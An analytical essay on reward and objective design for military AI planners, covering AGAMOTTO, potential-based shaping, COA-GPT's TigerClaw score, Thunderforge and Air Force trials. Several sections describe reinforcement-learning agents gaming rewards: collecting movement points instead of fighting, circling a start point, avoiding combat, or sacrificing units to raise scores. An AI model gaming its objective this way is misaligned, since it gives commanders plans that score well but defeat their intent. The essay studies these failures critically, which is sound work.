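*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning aid from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. The aid copies the positions of friendly and enemy units from the Army's tactical map software into a simulator, where it can either play out a leader's plan or train a program to find a better one. It is meant for squad and platoon leaders, who may have only a few hours to plan, so Corbett set a limit of six hours on a single gaming computer.

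The test mission was "attack to destroy", which means making an enemy force ineffective, usually by killing enough of it. Corbett chose this task because it is easy to measure. A squad of about ten soldiers attacked another of about the same size in a model of Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in California. Both sides had small arms only. The program received these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
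|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (run ends) | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed (run ends) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each own soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time runs out after 5,000 decisions (run ends) | 0 |

If movement is ignored, destroying ten enemy soldiers without loss earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5. If nine of the squad's ten soldiers die, the total is 9.5 − 9 × 0.50 = 5.0. A squad that avoids contact scores 0. Under this table, a victory with one survivor therefore scores well above keeping everyone alive and leaving the enemy in place.

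That ranking is right for some missions. If the enemy squad is about to fire on a helicopter full of troops, the commander may accept the loss. But she would probably rather have ten soldiers and try something else if she needs her squad to hold the village afterwards. The ranking reverses only if the penalty for each of her squad's dead exceeds 9.5/9, or about 1.06. The phrase "attack to destroy" doesn't indicate whether the penalty should be above or below 1.06, since that depends on what she wants her squad to do next.

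A higher penalty also makes the squad more reluctant to fight. Suppose it has an even chance of winning with one survivor and of being wiped out after killing nine enemies. The second outcome scores −5 − 10 × 0.50 + 9 × 0.45 = −5.95, so the fight averages about −0.5, already slightly worse than staying away. With a penalty of 1.06 instead of 0.50, the average drops to −5.8.

The penalty is also the same for the first death and the ninth, although the ninth does far more harm to the squad's ability to do another job. A designer could make the penalty grow as the squad shrinks, but the program would then need the number of surviving soldiers as an input. Corbett's program observes only its own position and its objective's, so it can't learn to attack at full strength and withdraw after heavy losses.

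### Rewards for movement

The movement rewards look too small to matter, but there are 5,000 decisions in a run. If the simulator pays them as printed, a squad that alternates between one step forward and one step back earns

2,500 × 0.002 − 2,500 × 0.0008 = 5 − 2 = +3.0

without firing a shot. This is arithmetic on the published table, and Corbett does not report any squad doing it. The text also mentions a small penalty at every step to encourage speed, which the table leaves out. A penalty above 0.0006 per decision would make stepping back and forth unprofitable.

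A squad that got closer to the enemy on all 5,000 decisions would earn even more: +10, slightly above the 9.5 for a perfect victory. A squad that wins keeps whatever it earned on the way, so a perfect victory after more than 250 steps towards the enemy still earns more in total. But the program discounts later rewards, with *γ* = 0.99. From 1,000 decisions away, a perfect victory is worth 9.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0004, a fifth of what the squad gets for its next step forward. So early in a run, the prospect of winning has almost no influence on what the program learns to do.

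### What the squads learned

Corbett trained the program five times, once with the standard settings and four times with one thing changed. "Curiosity" in the table below is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Training run | Average reward | Enemy kills per run | Own losses per run | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 229 |
| No curiosity | 8.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 155 |
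| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 212 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 209 |
| No rewards for individual casualties | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 211 |

All five finished within six hours, and none produced a ratio of kills to losses that Corbett would count as success. The three squads with the highest rewards killed nobody and lost nobody. Without deaths, the reward table gives a reward only for moving closer to the enemy, so these squads must have earned theirs that way. An average reward of 7.75 requires at least 3,875 steps towards the enemy. A squad could not earn nearly that much reward by stepping back and forth, so these squads were doing something else.

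They may have run out of time while still walking there. Corbett describes a step as a fraction of a metre, and at 20 centimetres a step, 4,000 steps cover only 800 metres. They could also have been approaching indirectly to collect more steps. Corbett does not report their routes, so it is impossible to tell. His own explanation is that training settled too early on locally optimal paths, which no small change would improve even though a very different path would score higher. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because the movement rewards give such paths high scores.

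The only program that killed anyone averaged a reward of 2.04. Its total is not directly comparable with the others because it received no reward for individual kills. But ten kills would have added only 4.5 points, still leaving it below the three programs that never fought. Someone choosing between these programs by average reward would pick one that never engages the enemy. Each setting was trained only once, so the results can't show that removing the casualty rewards caused the kills.

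Recording each term of the reward separately helps a designer see where the program's points come from. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, reports its reward this way. A similar report for AGAMOTTO would have shown almost 8 points for movement and none for the mission.

Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone will probably not produce plans quickly enough for small units. Simulating a plan the leader had already made worked better, with a squad following the route drawn on the map. However, the simulated soldiers could not take cover in buildings or call for artillery, so the simulation is mostly useful for estimating travel times, engagement ranges and casualties. Corbett has not yet measured whether it saves leaders time or effort.

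He suggests using the leader's own plan as an example for the program to learn from. He discusses two methods, both untested in AGAMOTTO:

- Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a second network to distinguish the leader's actions from the program's, and rewards the program when its actions pass for the leader's. The mission rewards play no part.
- Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) copies actions from examples in proportion to exp(*A*/*λ*), where *A* is how much more reward an action should bring than the average action in that situation, and *λ* sets how strongly this matters. With *λ* = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one.

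Corbett prefers AWAC because it can improve on the leader's plan. But AWAC would optimize for the same reward table, so it might replace a sound attack with a long walk that scores higher. Imitation avoids that problem but reproduces any flaws in the leader's plan.

### Potential-based shaping

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a learning program that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the objective's author did not want.

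The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With *γ* = 1, this is the rise or fall in potential. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching it and −1 for each step. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right and a step back left earn 2 − 1 = +1, and the bicycle can repeat them forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right, the step back also loses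 3. The two steps then earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

The same thing happens on any route. Over a run of *T* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted extra rewards add up to

*γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

which depends on where the run starts and ends and how long it takes, but not on the path. The potential of the final state has to be zero, and then the total is −Φ(*s*₀) for every run from the same start. Since every plan gets the same bonus, the bonus can't change which plan is best. It still helps with learning because it arrives step by step, so the program finds out early which moves were promising.

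In the proof, let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the best total the program can get after taking action *a* in state *s*. Shaping changes this total to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in that state, the best action is still the best. According to Ng and colleagues, no other form of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task. Other forms may be harmless in a particular mission, but the designer has to check.

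In AGAMOTTO, the potential could be −0.002 for each metre between the squad and the enemy. With *γ* = 1, a squad that starts 1,000 metres away earns 2 points for closing the whole distance, whether it walks straight there or goes back and forth first. If time runs out at 400 metres, the squad has earned 1.2 points, and setting the final potential to zero adds the other 0.8. A designer might leave out this adjustment because it seems odd to reward a squad for ground it never covered. That would create a small preference for ending the run near the enemy, but going back and forth would still earn nothing extra.

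Making the penalty for moving away equal to the reward for moving closer would not be enough. AGAMOTTO scores each decision by whether the squad moves closer or farther away, regardless of the distance. If the squad can vary its pace, it could take ten short steps forward and one long step back to where it started, and gain net reward each time.

Potentials also work for rewarding stages of a mission. Suppose the reward for the bridge mission gives the battalion a point each time it captures the far bank. The planner could learn to capture the bank, withdraw and capture it again. If holding the bank instead raises the potential by 1, the battalion loses the point it gained from the capture when it gives the bank up.

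The original theorem covers a single learner in a fixed environment, but an enemy may adapt. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extends the theorem to several players by proving that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

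The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, so any mistakes in the original reward remain. In AGAMOTTO, this shaping would remove the gain from loops, but a victory with one survivor would still score 5 and avoiding contact would still score 0. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version learned only marginally faster. Its main advantage was that changing the size of the shaping terms affected the result much less.

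### Whether agents need the extra rewards

Two projects on Generals.io, an online strategy game about capturing territory, reached different conclusions about shaping. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) used potentials based on the ratio between the player's and the enemy's land, army and castles:

*φ* = log(own/enemy) / log(maximum ratio)

Without shaping, the program soon settled on gathering an army and attacking, a strategy that experienced players could fend off. With shaping, it built a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks, and it won 71.9 per cent of its games against the version trained without shaping.

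The programs differed in style because shaping changed what each had learned by the time training stopped. The theorem does not cover this. It shows only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and neither program had found the best policy. This matters for a military planner because it too will nearly always stop short of the best policy.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that reached superhuman play with a reward only for winning and losing, even though its practice games lasted about 730 turns on average. In a smaller experiment, programs trained with a shaped reward led those trained without one by 150 Elo points after 24 hours, equivalent to winning about 70 per cent of games. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63 per cent.

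Shaping seems to matter most when training time is short. A laboratory can train for longer and reward only the final result, which avoids mistakes in the intermediate rewards. A squad leader with six hours and one computer probably can't. AGAMOTTO's designer therefore needs intermediate rewards more than most designers do, but has less time to find errors in them.

### Agents that avoid the enemy

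When a reward penalizes losses heavily, a program often learns first to stay away from the enemy. In *Learning Coordinated Maneuver in Adversarial Environments* (2024), simulated robots had to cross an area watched by an adversary. Without reshaped rewards, all of them stopped before entering it and waited for the simulation to end after 100 steps. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) report that a penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat, and they added a rule about ties to the battle simulator *TABX* to discourage this.

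*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) awards an aircraft between 1 and 2 points for shooting down an enemy, deducts 2 for being shot down or hitting a friendly aircraft, and deducts 5 for leaving the combat area. These values are meant to give an aircraft a negative total if it shoots down two opponents and then leaves the area, since it gets at most 4 − 5 = −1. Changing the penalty for hitting friendly aircraft made such incidents rarer, but the agents also flew more cautiously and more fights ended in draws.

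The same reward contains what may be a sign error. The designers say they encourage efficiency by taking the remaining ammunition into account, and add this term to the reward for a kill:

(maximum ammunition − remaining ammunition) / maximum ammunition

As printed, this term is 0 for an aircraft that still has all its ammunition and 1 for one that has used it all. If "efficiency" means saving ammunition, the term rewards the opposite. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but if it were also in the code, a commander who approved the phrase "encourage efficiency" would not have noticed it.

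The learning "commander", which decides which aircraft attack and which escape, has a different reward from the program that flies each aircraft. The commander gets 1 for a kill and −1 for a loss, so trading one aircraft for another scores zero, whereas the program flying an individual aircraft usually loses points on such a trade. The commander's reward also omits the penalty for hitting friendly aircraft. This reverses McKean's problem of measures at different levels, because the higher-level reward leaves out a penalty that the lower-level reward includes.

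### Rewards that preserve the force

Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, write that the designer can adapt the reward to prioritize preserving forces if a wargame calls for it. They present this as an advantage of reinforcement learning but do not test it.

Black has built a reward of this kind. In Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, his doctoral dissertation, and in a shorter paper, *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents fight on a map of hexagons, and the reward multiplies each gain in score by the share of the force that is left:

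(gain in score) × (current strength / original strength)

Multiplying each gain by the force's remaining fraction of strength makes a gain of 100 points worth 92 at 92 per cent strength and 60 at 60 per cent. Early losses therefore reduce the value of everything the force does later, which seems a reasonable way to express "fit to continue". But the multiplier alone never makes a ruinous victory score worse than doing nothing, because a force with a tenth of its strength left still gets 10 points for that gain, compared with zero for inaction.

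Losses on the last turn would also reduce the reward very little, because no later gains remain for them to shrink. This is probably why the reward includes a 25-point bonus at the end of the game. According to the shorter paper, the bonus discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the final turn.

The experiments with this reward compared different ways of describing the map to the agents. They show that agents can learn from such a reward, but not how many more units survive because of it. Measuring that would require training the same agent with and without the multiplier and counting both survivors and victories. The air combat result on friendly fire comes closer to such a test, and suggests that changing a penalty changes agents' behaviour but makes them somewhat worse at the rest of the mission.

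### Changing the mission without retraining

A commander may change the priorities when there is no time to retrain the planner. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a system that can produce a policy for each set of preferences, so the user can choose after training.

In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues trained a program to play MicroRTS, a small strategy game, with orders as an input. The team, from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the Dutch Faculty of Military Sciences and Tilburg University, trained it to follow 16 commands, such as HEAVY (build heavy units) and OFFENSE (take an attacking posture). Each command has a deadline and a test of success that software can check from the state of the game.

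Training aims for the best game result, provided that the program carries out each command successfully at least 80 per cent of the time. A separate weight for each command adjusts itself during training:

new weight = old weight + *η* × (0.80 − success rate)

where *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If the program neglects a command, the weight rises and following that command earns more. The designer chooses a success rate, which is easier to explain to a commander than a weight.

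By the end, all 16 success rates were between 0.75 and 1.00. Leenders and colleagues then checked whether the commands had any effect. From the same point in a game, they gave the program either a standard set of commands or a set with one changed, and compared what it did next.

| Command | What they measured | Standard commands | With this command |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAVY | Share of new army units that were heavy | 0.00 | 1.00 |
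| GROW | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| OFFENSE | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 |

HEAVY and GROW worked as intended. OFFENSE and HARASS had no detectable effect, although both had a 79 per cent success rate in training. The program could receive OFFENSE only once it had an army, and by then it usually passed the test anyway. In one set of constructed situations, it met the test for OFFENSE in all eight trials but advanced just as far under every other posture command. It also met the test for HARASS in 15 of 22 trials without sending more workers forward.

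Because the success rates were close to the target, nothing pushed the weights up, and more training would not have fixed the fault. Leenders and colleagues propose measuring obedience by the difference a command makes in the same situation, but they have not yet trained a program that way. Their results come from a single training run in a simple game, but the same problem could easily arise with a commander's intent. A planner told to "keep the battalion fit to continue" might meet that condition in most simulations because the simulated enemy is weak, and produce the same plan without the instruction.

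## Planners that work from the text without a stated objective

A commander can also skip the measures, weights and reward tables and ask a language model for a plan. The US armed forces have tried several programs that work in this or a similar way. These programs are fast, but it is hard to tell which priorities produced a given plan.

### Trade-offs without a formula

A planner without a formula still has to make trade-offs. If the enemy holds the bridge in strength, any plan to take it trades some casualties for some chance of success. A weighted sum sets the exchange rate between the two explicitly. A language model instead writes a plan one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on all the text so far. Those probabilities are computed from billions of internal numbers, none of which is the weight on casualties, so a staff officer has no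 such weight to look up or change.

She can try to estimate it from the model's choices. In the bridge example, plan A has a 15-point better chance of holding the bridge than plan B and keeps 60 per cent of the force. She can describe both plans to the model and ask which is better, then repeat the question while lowering the share of the force that B keeps. If the model prefers B until that share falls below 70 per cent, its choices imply that 15 points of chance are worth 10 points of force. In a battalion of 600, that makes one point of chance worth four soldiers, and the commander can say whether he agrees.

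The estimate may not hold for the next plan. An objective function applies the same exchange rate every time, but a language model may switch its preference at a different point if the officer rewords the question or lists the plans in the other order. It may also make one trade-off when it compares two plans and another when it writes one, in which case there is no single objective to estimate.

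The advantage of an implicit objective is that it can include things a written one leaves out, such as the bridge's condition. A language model's training text probably contains many accounts of river crossings, so the model may well avoid shelling the bridge without being told to. But the commander can't tell beforehand which unwritten considerations will affect the plan.

### COA-GPT

The best-documented planner of this kind is COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory (COA means "course of action"). Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it with GPT-4-Turbo, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. But the Army is still developing the program, and the test shows how hard it is to measure whether a plan fits a commander's intent.

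The researchers gave the model standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant and assign every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or go after a particular enemy unit. The instructions also included a few sentences of doctrine, which name the standard manoeuvres and the main offensive and defensive tasks but don't explain when to use them. The researchers then supplied the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of the units on both sides with their exact positions. Another version, built on GPT-4-Vision, also received a map image.

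The mission was to move the force east across a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and finally seize an objective called Lion East. This list of tasks does not include a reason for seizing the objective, the acceptable losses or the condition the force should be in afterwards. The US definition of a commander's intent requires a purpose, so by that definition the model never received a commander's intent.

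The only instruction about trade-offs was in the template for the answer. Each plan had to open with an overview that explained, among other things, why the plan was "acceptable". This meant that it balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained, but no number defined that balance. Because a language model writes in order, it wrote that each plan was acceptable before it had written a command for any unit.

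The test took place in TigerClaw, a scenario the laboratory had built in the science-fiction strategy game StarCraft II. The laboratory had changed the game's units to behave roughly like tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units, each representing roughly a company, attack 17 enemy units. Most enemy units move to fixed positions and defend the crossings, while one aviation unit flies a set patrol. For each variant of COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times, for a total of 50 runs per variant.

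Even without human feedback, the plans written from text alone scored higher on average than programs trained by reinforcement learning on the same scenario, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Feedback raised the average further and made the results more consistent. The best variant's mean score was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

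However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because it gives each unit only one command, at the start, whereas the human and the trained programs could react throughout the battle. This is plausible, since a unit that runs into a stronger enemy can't withdraw, but they did not test a version that could issue new orders.

The 50 runs also provide less evidence than 50 independent trials would, because they test only five plans. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan turn out much alike, and the spread in the results comes from differences among the plans. The model therefore wrote noticeably different plans from the same text. A search-based planner with a fixed objective would score all the plans by the same standard, but the model could balance cost against advantage differently in each answer.

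The researchers scripted the feedback to keep the comparison consistent, so every plan received the same two comments. They first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. They then told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges, split everything else except the aviation into two groups, and move those groups towards the enemy's two artillery units. Together, the comments covered all 16 units (two aviation, one scout and 13 others), leaving little open except how to divide the 13. The plan was mostly the human's after both rounds, so it isn't surprising that the results improved and became more alike.

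Neither comment includes an order to move to Lion East. Each unit carries out only its one command, so a force that followed the feedback would reach the objective only if the artillery were at or beyond it.

### What the TigerClaw score rewards

The mission ends with seizing an objective, but the researchers' score has no term for that, so a plan can ignore the objective and still score well. The score adds 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit neutralised, and subtracts 10 for each retreat back over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The table compares two invented outcomes.

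| Outcome | Units across | Enemy units neutralised | Own units lost | Lion East seized | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long fight near the bridges | 16 | 12 | 4 | No | 160 + 120 − 40 = 240 |
| Quick advance to the objective | 10 | 8 | 2 | Yes | 100 + 80 − 20 = 160 |

The long fight scores 80 points more, although it costs twice as many units and leaves the enemy in possession of the objective.

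The score also treats losses in a way that few commanders would accept. A unit that stays on the near bank as a reserve earns 0, and so does a unit that crosses and is destroyed without hitting anything (10 − 10 = 0). If it neutralises one enemy unit before it is destroyed, it earns 10, the same as a unit that crosses and survives without firing. Under this score, there is almost never a reason to hold a company back. Every unit has the same value, so losing the only scout counts no more than losing one of the nine tank companies.

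A unit gains 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for going back, so it can't collect points by moving back and forth, as a squad in AGAMOTTO could.

Before COA-GPT, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) used the same score to train reinforcement-learning programs in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*. They write that the score encodes the force's goals of crossing the wadi (a river valley that is often dry), neutralising the enemy and controlling certain locations, but the points they list cover only the crossing and the fighting. They add that designers could include further terms based on the commander's intent in the scenario's orders, so they evidently knew that the score did not yet represent all of that intent.

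The same team also ran TigerClaw in OpSim, a military simulator, with a different reward. It gave 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and half a point for damaging one, subtracted the same amounts for friendly units destroyed or damaged, and subtracted 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between the unit and its goal. Ten steps at ten kilometres from the goal therefore subtract 1 point, as much as losing a unit. This reward encourages the force to move towards its destination, which the StarCraft version does not do once the units are over the river. The two rewards would rank many plans for the same mission differently.

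Goecks and colleagues found that trained programs would sacrifice units if that raised the final score, which a human commander might not accept. They had added a penalty for losses but found it difficult to balance against the other goals. COA-GPT avoids this difficulty when it writes a plan, because it isn't given the score, but the difficulty returns when someone uses the score to judge the plan.

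### Alignment with the commander's intent

Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT is better than other AI methods at producing plans aligned with the commander's intent. Their results support only the narrower claims that the revised plans follow the feedback in the example they illustrate, and that the plans score well in the simulated battle. Following explicit corrections is useful, but the hard part of an intent is what the commander leaves unsaid. The simulation would also have given these plans the same score whatever the commander wanted.

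Suppose one commander needs Lion East as the starting point for another attack the next morning, while a second only wants to draw the enemy's reserves away from a battle elsewhere. The first should care a lot about how many units survive, while the second may not need Lion East at all, as long as the enemy believes he does. TigerClaw would give both commanders the same score for the same battle. To test alignment, researchers could give the model each intent in turn, with the same forces and terrain, and check whether the plans differ in the way the commanders would want. Leenders and colleagues used a similar test to show that two of their commands had no effect.

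Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, makes a similar criticism in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, calling the score a sum of kinetic events, such as crossings and kills, and comparing its count of enemy losses to the body count in Vietnam. The comparison is fair if a staff uses the score to choose between plans, which is tempting because COA-GPT simulates an approved plan and reports such figures. It is less fair as a criticism of how COA-GPT writes plans, because the model receives no reward for kills and only the mission would direct it to seek them.

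Gallitelli's summary of the score lists points for seizing key terrain, but the published terms give points only for crossing a bridge. The mistake is easy to make because anyone who has read the mission would expect the score to include its objective. A commander who sees a high total would probably also assume that the score includes it.

He also objects that COA-GPT starts with the exact position of every unit and that its simulations leave out the confusion of a real battle. He would like a later version to attach confidence estimates to its plans and revise them as the battle develops. Revising orders might well reduce the losses. Confidence estimates would help only if they referred to the right event, since a plan with a 90 per cent chance of a high TigerClaw score might still be unlikely to take Lion East.

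Gallitelli lists the number of plans as one advantage. A staff usually has time to evaluate two or three, but a program like COA-GPT could generate dozens, and the commander could then select the one that best fits the intent. Someone still has to compare those plans, however. If a program does it, the program needs a standard of comparison, and that standard is an objective, which the language model had seemed to make unnecessary.

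### COA-GPT at Fort Irwin

COA-GPT has since become a test bed in which researchers can swap in new components, including AI capabilities, without rebuilding the rest. In July 2026 the Army took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin in California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the program could cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The announcement gives no measurements from the exercise.

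Amar Marathe, who manages COA-GPT, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. This is more cautious than the 2024 paper's conclusion that the plans already fitted the commander's intent. Part of the reason may be that the earlier test involved one user and one plan, while several headquarters now have to direct the same software.

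The laboratory's response is an interface, developed with Hyssos Tech, that lets leaders at several levels of command draw on a shared map. Drawing should reduce one kind of error, since an arrow that ends at a particular bridge shows which bridge the commander means. It also works well for boundaries and routes, which a program can turn into constraints, but less well for purpose. An arrow over the bridge looks the same whether the brigade needs to cross at dawn or the commander only wants the enemy to think so, and no symbol shows how many casualties the commander would accept for the bridge. The commander would still have to state these in words or numbers.

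### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a larger project, for the headquarters that plan American operations across whole regions of the world. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the unit wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operations plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action and compare the results. The Washington Times (2025) listed the main suppliers: Scale AI for the agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps), Anduril for other software and Microsoft for the language models.

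That May, US Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use its work on Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An official quoted in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) called it the command's first use of online AI tools for this purpose. In January 2026, Scale AI wrote that the agents would eventually run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and validate plans, so that commanders would base their decisions on probabilities.

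Before the agents can report that a plan succeeds in 70 per cent of simulations, someone has to define success in terms the simulator can test. The language model may draft the plan from the text alone, but the wargame used to evaluate it needs the measures, thresholds and weights of an ordinary objective. The staff, and not only the supplier, should be able to see these criteria.

Scale AI advertises one result from this work, a 36 per cent gain in speed. *Decision-Ready AI*, on the company's website, gives the figure for mission analysis but does not name a test. The fullest description is second-hand, in *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America item that relays a Breaking Defense piece about a Scale AI eBook. The item attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster,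 with output at least as good as that of control groups. It does not name the organisation or say how many teams took part or who judged the output. Until the test report is public, the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim.

A sponsored page for Scale AI's eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, also broadens the claim by advertising a 36 per cent cut in strategic and operational planning time. Mission analysis is only the first part of planning. If it takes a quarter of the total time, doing it in 36 per cent less time shortens the whole process by 9 per cent.

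The test could still be useful evidence if the organisation published it. A careful comparison of the teams' mission analyses would show whether the software helps people understand an order or only process it faster. A team that listed every specified task but missed the purpose could score well on completeness and still pass a bad objective along.

### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force tested machine-generated courses of action in 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The systems had to recommend how to respond to a threat, a battle-management decision that staff must make much faster than a brigade plan. In one experiment, two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs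 the team responsible, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster.

More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is an average of over 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 options in a few minutes, so the order in which they are listed matters. Collins reports that the systems ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent. They must therefore have turned the intent into some basis for comparison, either a formula or a language model's judgement. If that step went wrong, the best solution could have been ranked 250th, and generating more options could have pushed it further down the list.

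According to Ohlund, as quoted by Osborn (2026) in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*, the experiments were meant to find out whether AI is ready, whether industry has usable tools or how much more development they need, and how good the AI's output is. He said that all the hypotheses proved true, with varying degrees of improvement. Output quality could include fidelity to the commander's intent, but it could equally mean that a solution is valid, for example that the aircraft has enough fuel and carries the right weapon. A valid recommendation can still use the last available fighters on a threat the commander would have let go.

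The published results from COA-GPT, Thunderforge and DASH concern speed, the number of options, a game score or an unspecified kind of quality. None appears to measure how faithfully a plan follows a commander's intent. The closest measurements are still those that Alrashedy and colleagues made with the board game Risk.

One reason may be that fidelity is harder to score. In November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser for Army intelligence, said that AI had proved useful for automated target recognition but had been repeatedly overpromised for intelligence analysis. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that automated analysis "doesn't exist today", because analysis is partly an art. Developers can count errors in target recognition because an object in a photograph either is a tank or isn't, but to check a plan against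 what a commander would have wanted, they would have to ask the commander.

That makes a test slower but still possible. The Air Force could combine Shattuck's use of commanders as judges with the blind grading of CADET's plans. A commander would write an intent for each of the 20 problems, then grade the top-ranked machine solution alongside one from a human staff, without knowing which was which.

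## Why a small omission can produce a badly wrong recommendation

A commander who rejects a machine's plan needs to know what to change in its objective. The objective may omit a quantity, give one the wrong weight or threshold, cover too short a period, or predate a change in the situation. These errors lead to different kinds of bad plan, so staff can try to infer the error from the plan.

| Error | Example at the bridge | What the plan looks like |
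|---|---|---|
| Missing quantity | Nobody listed the safety of the supply road | Very good on every listed measure, with nothing spent on the road |
| Wrong weight | A minute saved counts as much as a soldier | A large sacrifice on one goal for a small gain on another |
| Wrong threshold | The limit is 70 per cent of the force, but the next task needs 80 | Losses that stop just inside the limit |
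| Horizon too short | Scoring ends at 06:00 | No reserve or ammunition left at 06:01 |
| Overtaken by events | The brigade has found another crossing | An efficient attack on a bridge that nobody needs |

A threshold set slightly too low tends to do limited harm. If the translator enters 70 per cent when the next task needs 80, the plan falls at most ten points short by the planner's own estimates.

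As with the three bridge plans, a wrong weight matters only if it changes which plan scores highest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a very small weight is enough to do this. Suppose the final goal is worth 100 points, but the program then has to wait 1,000 steps for another chance to score them, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. If the designer also gives 5 points for each step spent at a halfway stage, the program scores most by staying there forever. AGAMOTTO's movement rewards carried a similar risk.

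Suppose the enemy counterattacks at 08:00, but the planner ignores everything after 06:00. One plan uses nearly all the ammunition, which gives it a 0.85 chance of holding the bridge at 06:00 but only a 0.4 chance of then surviving the counterattack. A second plan uses less ammunition and has a 0.80 chance of holding the bridge at 06:00 and a 0.9 chance of then surviving the counterattack. The planner picks the first plan, although its chance of still holding the bridge after the counterattack is 0.34, compared with 0.72 for the second.

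An objective that was correct when the translator wrote it can become wrong as the situation changes. Updating the planner's map every ten minutes doesn't help if the objective stays the same, because the planner will only find better ways to take a bridge that no longer serves the commander's intent.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared some of these errors in small simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and an aeroplane game. They trained programs on nine deliberately faulty rewards, then scored them on the true reward, meaning the one the designer wanted. Four of the faulty rewards had a wrong weight, and in only one of those cases did the true reward fall as the networks grew larger. The other five measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing, and in four of those cases the true reward fell. Nine hand-made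 cases can't establish a general rate. One of the apparently harmless weights involved smooth flying in the aeroplane game, but longer training on a reward that undervalued smoothness eventually lowered the true reward.

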